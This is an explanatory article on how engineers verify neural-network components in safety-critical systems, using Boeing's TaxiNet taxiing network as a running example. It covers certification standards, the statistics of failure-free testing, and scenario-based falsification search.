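# Verifying probabilistic AI components in safety-critical systems: simulation, formal methods, runtime monitoring and deterministic replay

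## What these components are and why ordinary software verification does not cover them

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people, cause serious property damage or harm the environment, and gives aircraft, cars and medical devices as examples. Engineers now want to build learned components into such systems. These are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers want them mainly for perception, because nobody knows how to write rules that turn a grid of pixels into "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead", and neural networks do this better than any other method.

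A system needs both verification and validation before it goes into service. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines verification as establishing that the system was built to its specification, and validation as establishing that it is fit for its safety purpose. A brake controller whose specification omits icy roads can pass verification and still fail validation.

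### How engineers verify conventional software

Before anyone writes code, a safety team lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides what the system must do about it. Those decisions become written requirements, and all later work refers back to them.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules. The safety team gives each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) down to E, which carries no objectives. Before writing the code, developers refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements and, for Levels A to C, into low-level requirements.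 At each step they record which item came from which, so a reviewer can trace any test back to the requirement it checks.

For example, a warning might have to sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code has one decision with two conditions, "low" and "gear up". At Level A, the tests must meet modified condition/decision coverage, which means that the decision takes both outcomes, each condition takes both values, and each condition is shown to change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: low with gear up (warning), low with gear down (silence), and high with gear up (silence). If the requirements-based tests don't run some branch of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody required.

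Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit in *Explicate ’78*. They found that the standard's evidence addresses only whether software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements state. Correct software is safe only if those requirements include everything safety needs, which a separate safety process must ensure. A team can therefore follow the standard perfectly and still produce unsafe software if the requirements are bad.

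Car makers work in a similar way under ISO 26262: they analyse hazards, set safety goals and gather evidence whose rigour depends on the risk. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that ISO 26262, DO-178C and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 all concentrate on hazards from malfunction, where part of the system stops doing what its designers intended.

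### Where a learned component breaks the chain

A neural network's source code is short, mostly loops of multiplication and addition. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, which are thousands or millions of numbers set during training. No engineer can say which requirement an individual weight serves, so engineers cannot complete the trace from requirement to code.

Test coverage also loses its value for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work in the industry (Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace), observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of branches, but Goodloe finds that target easy to reach and not very meaningful. Full coverage was useful in the landing-gear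 example because each branch matched a case that somebody had thought about, whereas individual neurons don't match such cases.

A deeper problem is the requirement itself. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to test against, because it doesn't settle whether to include a person pushing a bicycle, a person in a dinosaur costume or a reflection in a shop window. A conventional specification states precisely that if condition ψ holds at the start, the program finishes in a state where condition φ holds. Goodloe calls a requirement that engineers can refine into that form an "actionable specification", and asks what the actionable specification of a hummingbird would be. In practice, the labelled training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies note that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends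 on an input that lies between two training examples getting an answer between their two answers, which some learning methods make hard to ensure. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, similarly told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements.

This difficulty comes more from the task than from the neural network. Collins Aerospace trained a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Engineers already know how to calculate a good cruising altitude, so they can define a correct answer, whereas perception has no older algorithm to compare against. The altitude function is also only advisory, at Level D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on a way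 to show compliance.

Then there are the errors. When conventional software misbehaves, there is a wrong line or a wrong requirement somewhere, and an engineer can correct it. A network can be wrong while every line of its code is right. The National Academies give the example of a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as its evidence for "bear". Bensalem and colleagues split a network's error rate on new inputs into three parts:

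- estimation error, because training did not find the best weights for this network design;
- approximation error, because even the best weights for this design fall short of the best possible classifier;
- Bayes error, because the data are ambiguous, as when two people label the same image differently.

More training data or a better design can shrink the first two, but training cannot remove the Bayes error, although better data collection can reduce it. None of the three is a bug that a code review could catch.

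A car that misses a pedestrian in low sun, with an intact camera and bug-free software, has therefore not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a working function is not good enough. ISO 8800, published in late 2024, covers learned components in road vehicles. It makes the quality and origin of the training data part of the safety argument, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). Aviation is further behind. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, lists its planned machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 on its working group's web page, *WG-114*. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only Levels C and D because the group has not agreed on guidance for the two most critical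 levels.

### TaxiNet, the running example

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes its learned component, a 24-layer network called TaxiNet. The network takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture from a camera on the aircraft and outputs two numbers: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre-line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A conventional controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft, and the cycle repeats with a new picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it senses next.

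Two limits define safe operation. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre-line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. Its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off, because beyond that angle it is hard to manoeuvre back. Boeing supplied both limits, using the dimensions of the taxiway.

Both limits apply to the aircraft rather than the network, and measuring whether a wheel is 8 metres from a painted line does not require defining what a picture of a taxiway looks like. Where a component has no actionable specification, Goodloe recommends writing one for the system around it. The evidence must then cover the whole control loop. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's average error was 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. These averages are well below the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, but they give little evidence that the aircraft will stay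 within those limits. A single estimate that is 3 metres out may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while a smaller error that is always in the same direction can steer the aircraft off the pavement.

### Four things that "probabilistic" can mean

People in the field disagree about whether learned components are random. EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while Bezzecchi and colleagues say the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". Much of the disagreement is about the word "random", which covers four different situations, and a method that handles one may not help with another.

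TaxiNet is a fixed function that is wrong on some inputs. Once training has ended and the engineers have frozen the weights, the network is a very long formula: the same pixels give the same estimate, and an image that fools it will fool it every time. Embedded Computing Design blames machine learning for breaking the rule that the same inputs produce the same outputs, which is a mistake for a network of this kind. What the engineer loses is the ability to work out from the code which inputs will fail. Probability enters only with the question of how often those inputs turn up, as the error rate that Bensalem and colleagues use for a classifier makes plain:

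$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer on input $x$, $f(x)$ is the true answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. The only randomness is in which input occurs in operation, with $O_p(x)$ the probability of input $x$, so running the same image again gives no new information. Formal methods suit this case well because a proof can cover every input in a defined set. Tests on fresh images estimate $G$, and a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system in operation, can raise an alarm on images the network is likely to get wrong.

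A language model is different because its randomness is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Because one passed test is weak evidence, engineers have to run the same input many times and bound the failure probability statistically, which is called statistical model checking when the requirement is formal. They can also remove the randomness by fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable fragment. The model then becomes a fixed function, so an input that produces an error will produce the same error every time.

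Execution nondeterminism means that runs with identical inputs, including the random seed, can differ because of timing, the order of arithmetic or the hardware. Conventional avionics guidelines prevent much of it; Goodloe mentions their bans on recursion and on allocating memory while the program runs. It causes the most trouble in debugging. If a simulated aircraft can leave the taxiway in one run and stay on it in the next, with the same scenario and software, an engineer cannot tell from a successful run after a repair whether the repair worked. Deterministic replay solves this problem by re-running a recorded execution so that it behaves exactly as it did before.

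The remaining source of chance is the environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that one position on the taxiway corresponds to many images, depending on light, weather and temporary sensor faults. Changing the network's software does not remove this variation, and a proof about the network alone does not establish how often fog occurs. Engineers either sample the variation by simulating many situations or include it in a mathematical model and calculate with that, which is called probabilistic model checking.

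A frozen network in a changing environment looks random from the outside, which is probably why people mix these cases up. Running the component repeatedly on the recorded input, from the same internal state, helps to separate them. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the fault is in the learned function, and the environment determined when the fault appeared. If the answer changes, the test can be repeated with a fixed random seed. Any variation that remains came from the execution, and the rest came from sampling.

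### The four methods

Simulation, formal methods and runtime monitoring all need a requirement precise enough to check. Goodloe gives the example that a monitor can check whether an autopilot has kept the aircraft inside a permitted area, but no monitor can check whether a classifier was right to report a Persian cat. Replay needs only a good recording, but it explains a failure that has already happened and by itself gives no assurance about later flights.

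| Method | Evidence it yields | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Specific runs that break a requirement, or a statistical bound on how often runs break it | The simulator resembles the real world, and for a bound, situations occur in it as often as they do in service |
| Formal methods | A proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set, or a calculated failure probability for a model of the closed loop | The mathematical model matches the real network, vehicle and surroundings |
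| Runtime monitoring | An alarm in operation when a stated condition fails, so that a simpler fallback can take over | The system can measure the condition, and the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work |
| Deterministic replay | An exact repeat of a recorded run, in which engineers can locate a fault and test a repair | The recording captured every input and every source of variation that mattered |

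## Stating the requirement and working out how much testing it would take

Before testing TaxiNet, engineers have to decide where and when the aircraft will taxi, what counts as a failure, and how often they can tolerate one. The tolerable rate largely determines how many tests they need. At the rates aviation expects, testing alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### From a hazard to a formula

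The operating conditions (in industry terms, the operational design domain) are the stated range of places, weather, traffic and other circumstances in which people may use the system. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) defined them for TaxiNet in a short program that draws random starting situations for a flight simulator. The time is between 6 am and 6 pm. Two runs in three are dry, and the rest have rain and matching cloud. The aircraft starts on a runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centre-line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it, and TaxiNet then steers for 30 seconds. The team chose these ranges of position and heading so that the aircraft could always get back to the line within ten seconds. With wider ranges, some runs would fail however well the network worked. The program doesn't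 include night or snow, so these tests give no evidence about either.

The hazard is an aircraft running off the pavement. Boeing's main requirement in this study was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre-line, which is much stricter than the 8-metre limit described earlier. A strict limit reveals poor steering before it becomes dangerous, but the rate at which runs break it is not an accident rate, so a team also needs to count the runs that leave the pavement.

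The program that checks the requirement has to read the aircraft's true position from the simulator. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses a TaxiNet system in which the network's estimates always lie within the safe range, so a check on those estimates would pass every run, including runs in which the aircraft leaves that range.

Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen, or never happen, over time. With CTE for the cross-track error in metres, "always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre-line" becomes:

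$$\varphi_{\text{always}} = \Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}| \le 1.5)$$

The box means "at every moment from now on". A run that starts 8 metres out breaks this rule immediately, so for those runs Fremont and colleagues allowed ten seconds to recover:

$$\varphi_{\text{eventually}} = \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}| \le 1.5)$$

The diamond means "at some moment within the next ten seconds". The formula requires the aircraft to get within 1.5 metres of the line in that time and then stay there. If the box came first, the formula would only require the aircraft to be back near the line within ten seconds after any moment, and an aircraft that weaved across the runway for the whole run could satisfy it.

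A plain pass or fail treats a run that strays 1.6 metres the same as one that strays 30. The team's software therefore calculates a robustness score, ρ, which is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails, and whose size is the margin. The second formula only constrains the aircraft from the tenth second on, so its score is

$$\rho = \min_{t \ge 10}\,\bigl(1.5 - |\mathrm{CTE}(t)|\bigr)$$

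If the aircraft's greatest offset after ten seconds is 1.2 metres, ρ is +0.3, and if it is 4 metres, ρ is −2.5. Near one runway intersection the scores fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft was more than 30 metres from the line. When a requirement combines several limits, the usual rule takes the smallest margin as the score. The margins must first be put on a common scale, because 0.3 metres can't be compared directly with 5 degrees.

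In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the ten-second requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway altogether 9.1% of the time.

### Choosing a rate and a confidence level

A failure rate needs a unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per hour for a system in continuous control, and failures per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown. They think a rate per flight may suit avionics better than a rate per hour, because flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing. For TaxiNet, the natural unit is one taxi run.

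The best-known reliability requirement in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The team must also choose a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure would give a correct bound if repeated on fresh data. The usual choice is 95%. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), reports that car makers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, which cuts the amount of testing by more than three-quarters.

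### How many runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs will get through 1,000 runs without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. The tester wants $n$ large enough that a system this bad would have at most a small chance, α, of a clean record:

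$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of simulated taxiing. When $p$ is small, the result is close to $3/p$.

The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails at least once in 1,000 runs on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of passing the test. The chance that this particular system is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

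If one run fails, the team can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit $p_U$ is the failure probability at which so few failures would have probability α:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

With no failures, the formula above applies and the required number of runs is about $3/p$. With one failure, it rises to about $4.7/p$, or 4,742 runs for $p = 0.001$. With two, it rises to about $6.3/p$.

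A team that plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and continues to 4,742 has given itself two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence level is about 92%. The team has to fix the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before it starts, or use a method designed for checking the data repeatedly.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

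For one failure in a billion hours, the same formula gives about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

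They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million independently of the others, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs may not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one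 version is more likely to defeat another. The same reasoning applies to two networks processing images of the same glare on a wet runway.

None of this makes a billion-hour requirement meaningless. It means that a team claiming to meet one needs evidence besides test hours.

### What driverless fleets have logged

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

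By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in March, Waymo would have passed 275 million in early July.

That does not complete the test, because a death occurred during those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so the comparison has to include this one. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet. Waymo compares its cars with human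 drivers on surface streets in the same areas, none of which gets significant snow, and advises against using national averages.

Injuries are common enough that driving can show whether a system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety broadly supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. Clubic adds, however, that the robotaxis crashed 4% more often in Austin, and that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

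### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes independent runs. Runs that start from random situations satisfy this reasonably well, but successive camera pictures within a run do not, because each is almost identical to the last. At ten pictures a second, five minutes of taxiing yields about 3,000 pictures. A team that counted each picture as a separate test would claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 from that one drive.

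It also assumes that tests resemble use. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, so its overall failure rate depends on the mix of times. Suppose a system fails on 1% of early-morning runs and 0.01% of all others. If early mornings make up 1% of the tests, its failure rate in testing is about 0.0002. If they make up 10% of actual use, the rate in service is about 0.0011, more than five times higher, and extra test runs with the same mix would not reveal the difference. Fast computers have made long simulated tests much easier to run since the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each answer was right.

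The third assumption, that the system stays the same, is a particular problem for learned components. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet twice on pictures from the same scenario program, changing only how the pictures were sampled. The two new versions met the ten-second requirement in 82% and 83% of runs, but one left the runway in 3.9% of runs and the other in 0.6%. The better version still handled the runway intersection badly. Counting one version's runway departures would have given a poor estimate of the other's.

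Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long period without failures can show that a fix introduced no new fault. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so the safe practice is to freeze the network before the counted tests begin and, after any retraining, to restart the count from zero with freshly drawn runs. The runs that failed earlier are still worth repeating to check the repair, but they can't count towards the 2,995 because the team may have trained the new network on them.

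### What prior evidence can save

Starting from zero seems wasteful when a team has years of experience with similar systems. Bayesian methods let it use that experience: the team states a belief about the failure rate before the test, then updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$:

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

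The numbers $a$ and $b$ represent the prior belief. For someone with no prior knowledge, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

With $a$ kept at 1, $b$ acts as extra failure-free hours added to those observed in testing. If a team wants a 50% chance that the system will run for 3,000 hours without failing, and can justify setting $b$ to 2,000, it needs only 1,000 failure-free hours of testing. If it wants the same chance for a million hours but can test for only 1,000, it needs a $b$ of 999,000. The test then supplies only 0.1% of the hours behind the conclusion, and the rest come from the prior belief.

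Such a large credit is hard to justify. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the team knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is only 11 in 12. Even that figure assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between software products. A team that wants to count hours from an old network toward its retrained successor has the same problem.

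### The case for a provable probabilistic target

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that developers of cars and robots should stop trying to prove that a system is safe in every possible scenario, because such proofs become unmanageable in complicated surroundings. Ordinary testing is manageable but guarantees nothing. They propose proving instead that the average risk is below a stated threshold, θ:

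$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[f(s)] < \theta$$

Here $P$ describes how often each scenario $s$ occurs, and $f(s)$ is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Developers would use formal proof for the scenarios it can handle, use statistics for the rest, and lower θ as the system improves.

He and colleagues accept that the observed failure rate is not enough on its own. The proof must add an allowance for each of three errors: the scenario model may give the wrong frequencies, the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and the system may behave differently in simulation than in reality. The total must stay below θ.

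The old infeasibility argument still applies here, because more runs, or sampling methods that need fewer of them, can reduce the chance error but not the other two. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that arises once in 100,000 runs, and the scenario model gives it a rate of one in 200,000. This error alone understates the risk by 5 in a million, which is 5,000 times the total allowed risk if θ is one in a billion. The proposal describes well what a team would have to show, and a team might manage it for a θ of one in 1,000, but the proposal doesn't provide a way to show it for one in a billion.

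An average can also hide a danger concentrated in a few situations. TaxiNet could meet a modest θ over a long runway and still steer off the runway at the same intersection almost every time. A team can guard against this by setting separate limits for situations it knows to be dangerous, but not for those nobody has thought of.

Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, considering such figures unobtainable and an invitation to self-deception. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the practitioners that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that it is useful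 to know before deployment if a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence. They would rather see a regulator openly accept a less stringent requirement for a system's first years in service, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than see engineers stretch the evidence to fit a stricter one.

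## Writing scenarios and searching them for failures

Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but many failures are far more common. TaxiNet, for example, left the runway in about one of every eleven random runs. A team needs to find such failures and their causes before it starts counting runs without failures. To do this, engineers write a scenario, which describes a situation with variable parameters, and have a program search for parameter values that make the system violate a requirement. They call this search falsification.

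### From a sentence to a single run

A scenario usually starts as a sentence or two. Esen and Liao (2023) give an example for a self-parking car in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*. Two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, and the nearer one may hide the other, who steps into the car's path. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while it is moving.

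The operating conditions supply the range for each parameter. This car drives at up to 2.8 metres per second, and a one-way lane is at least 3 metres wide. A concrete run needs a single value for each parameter. For example, the car might be travelling at 2.1 metres per second in a 3.4-metre lane when the pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead.

Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for writing such ranges down, together with how likely each value is. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. A simplified version of the TaxiNet program described earlier could look like this:

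```
param hour = Range(6, 18)          # 6 am to 6 pm
param cloud = Uniform("clear", "overcast", "stratus")
offset = Range(-8, 8)              # metres from the centre-line
distance = Range(0, 2000)          # metres along the runway
ego = Plane at offset @ distance, facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

"Ego" is the usual name for the vehicle under test. `Range` makes all values between its limits equally likely, and `Uniform` does the same for the items in a list. Each draw from the program gives one complete starting situation, such as 8:12 am under stratus cloud, 5.3 metres left of the line, 640 metres along the runway and pointing 12 degrees to the right. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) contains the full program, which also sets the rain.

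Searching a few parameters like these is much easier than searching the 216,000 colour values in one TaxiNet picture. Any failure found this way is also a situation a person can recognise.

### Where scenarios come from

Test scenarios can come from hazard analysis, which covers situations that safety teams already worry about. Some of these are now standard. According to *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), ISO 34502 lists 24 critical scenarios for motorways, 21 of which involve two vehicles. Scenarios can also come from recorded traffic, which shows what drivers ordinarily do. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp collected more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from one motorway data set (*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, 2024).

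Ordinary traffic contains few crashes, so teams also use accident reports. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn Californian reports of accidents involving autonomous cars into 33 scenarios. It then varied the weather and the other vehicles' behaviour to produce 4,373 scenarios, which led to 1,788 unexpected behaviours in Autoware, an open-source driving system. These include clumsy or jerky driving as well as dangerous driving. Each new scenario adds one element to an earlier one, so an engineer can compare the two runs to see which element caused the trouble. Ji and colleagues traced some of the behaviours to specific defects in Autoware's code.

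Language models have made this conversion faster. *ScenicRules* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, writes a Scenic program from a summary of a collision report in about 30 seconds, and that a person typically needs to make only minor corrections. It used the programs in a driving benchmark. A reviewer still has to check that the model has kept the mistake or fault that caused the crash. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a T-junction crash in which a car's brakes failed. The generated scenario correctly sent the car into the junction, even though a car with working brakes would have stopped.

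Traffic law is another source of scenarios. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn ten traffic rules into scenario parameters, then searched for violations by Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They grouped rules that apply at the same place so that one search could cover more than one rule. For example, a car that crosses a stop line may break the yellow-light rule or the red-light rule, depending only on the signal. Their tool made Apollo break all ten rules, taking 5.1 minutes per rule on average. The best earlier tool made it break nine, at 9.0 minutes each, and the others no more than three.

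### Measuring coverage

To see how much of the operating conditions its runs have reached, a team can divide each parameter into bins and count the bins it has used. *WM-Cov* (2026) defines the coverage of a parameter $d$ in this way:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_d = \frac{\text{bins of } d \text{ with at least one run}}{\text{all permitted bins of } d}$$

Suppose a team divides TaxiNet's scenario into 12 hours, 6 cloud types and 10 stretches of runway. Twelve runs can cover every bin, but the clear-sky runs might all be in the morning. Pairwise coverage guards against this by counting pairs of bins, such as "2 pm and clear". There are 120 pairs of hour and runway stretch, so pairwise coverage needs at least 120 runs, and a well-chosen 120 will cover the other pairs too. Covering every combination of all three parameters takes 720 runs. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*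 (2026) recommends that a minimum test set cover pairs or triples of the influential factors and add values at the edges of their ranges.

A high coverage score is weak evidence of safety. A single passing run fills a bin even though other values in that bin may fail, and the score depends on which bins the team chose. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% coverage under some conditions, but they left the question of whether the recordings themselves were complete to future research. A low score is more useful because it shows the team which bins it has not tested.

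### How the search chooses the next run

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for every parameter and run the simulation.
2. Calculate the robustness score, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure.
3. Save the parameters and the score in a table.
4. Use the table to choose the next values.

Suppose runs that start 2, 4 and 6 metres from the centre-line pass with margins of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2 metres. None has failed, but the margin is shrinking, so 8 metres is a reasonable distance to try next. This works only if the same parameters give roughly the same margin each time.

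Random sampling doesn't use the table and chooses each run independently, so it cannot get stuck in one region. It also runs easily on many computers at once. If the scenario's probabilities match real use, the results give a failure rate directly. Random sampling is slow when failures are rare, because most runs produce none. Halton sampling, a variant, spreads the runs evenly so that a small number leaves fewer gaps.

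Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to fit a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then picks a setting with a low predicted score or a high uncertainty. This works well for slow simulations with few parameters, where each run is worth choosing carefully, but poorly in less tidy situations. For example, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) reports that the method needed several adaptations to handle environments made of collections of obstacles.

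Cross-entropy search runs a batch of simulations, keeps the lowest-scoring runs, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. This produces a distribution concentrated on failures, which engineers can use to generate new training images. But the search can settle on one group of failures and stop sampling elsewhere.

Adaptive stress testing usually controls the surroundings at every step of a run, such as how a pedestrian moves and how much noise a sensor adds. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash, regardless of probability, will find plenty of irrelevant ones.

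The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences and learns which earn the most reward. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward at each step as:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

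Here $p(a)$ is the probability of disturbance $a$, $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ is how far the run ended from a failure, and α and β are large numbers. The penalty drives the program to find a failure. The program then searches for more probable failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A crash that needs ten disturbances with a probability of one half each scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9, which is higher than the −9.2 for a crash that needs a single 1-in-10,000 disturbance.

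Julian and colleagues tried this on a small network that does TaxiNet's job. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was within about a metre of the centre-line after 20 seconds. Their search then altered the brightness of every pixel slightly, once a second, using a verification tool to find the most damaging changes. It found no failure with changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range, but at 2.8% it found changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Random changes of up to 3.5% never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres from the line. The failing runs crossed the centre-line in a gap between its painted dashes, while runs that crossed elsewhere stayed on the taxiway. Real cameras are unlikely to produce the worst possible noise every second, so the result is better evidence of a weak spot than of a likely accident.

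Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe two limits of the method. It needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and it can return a failure that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall.

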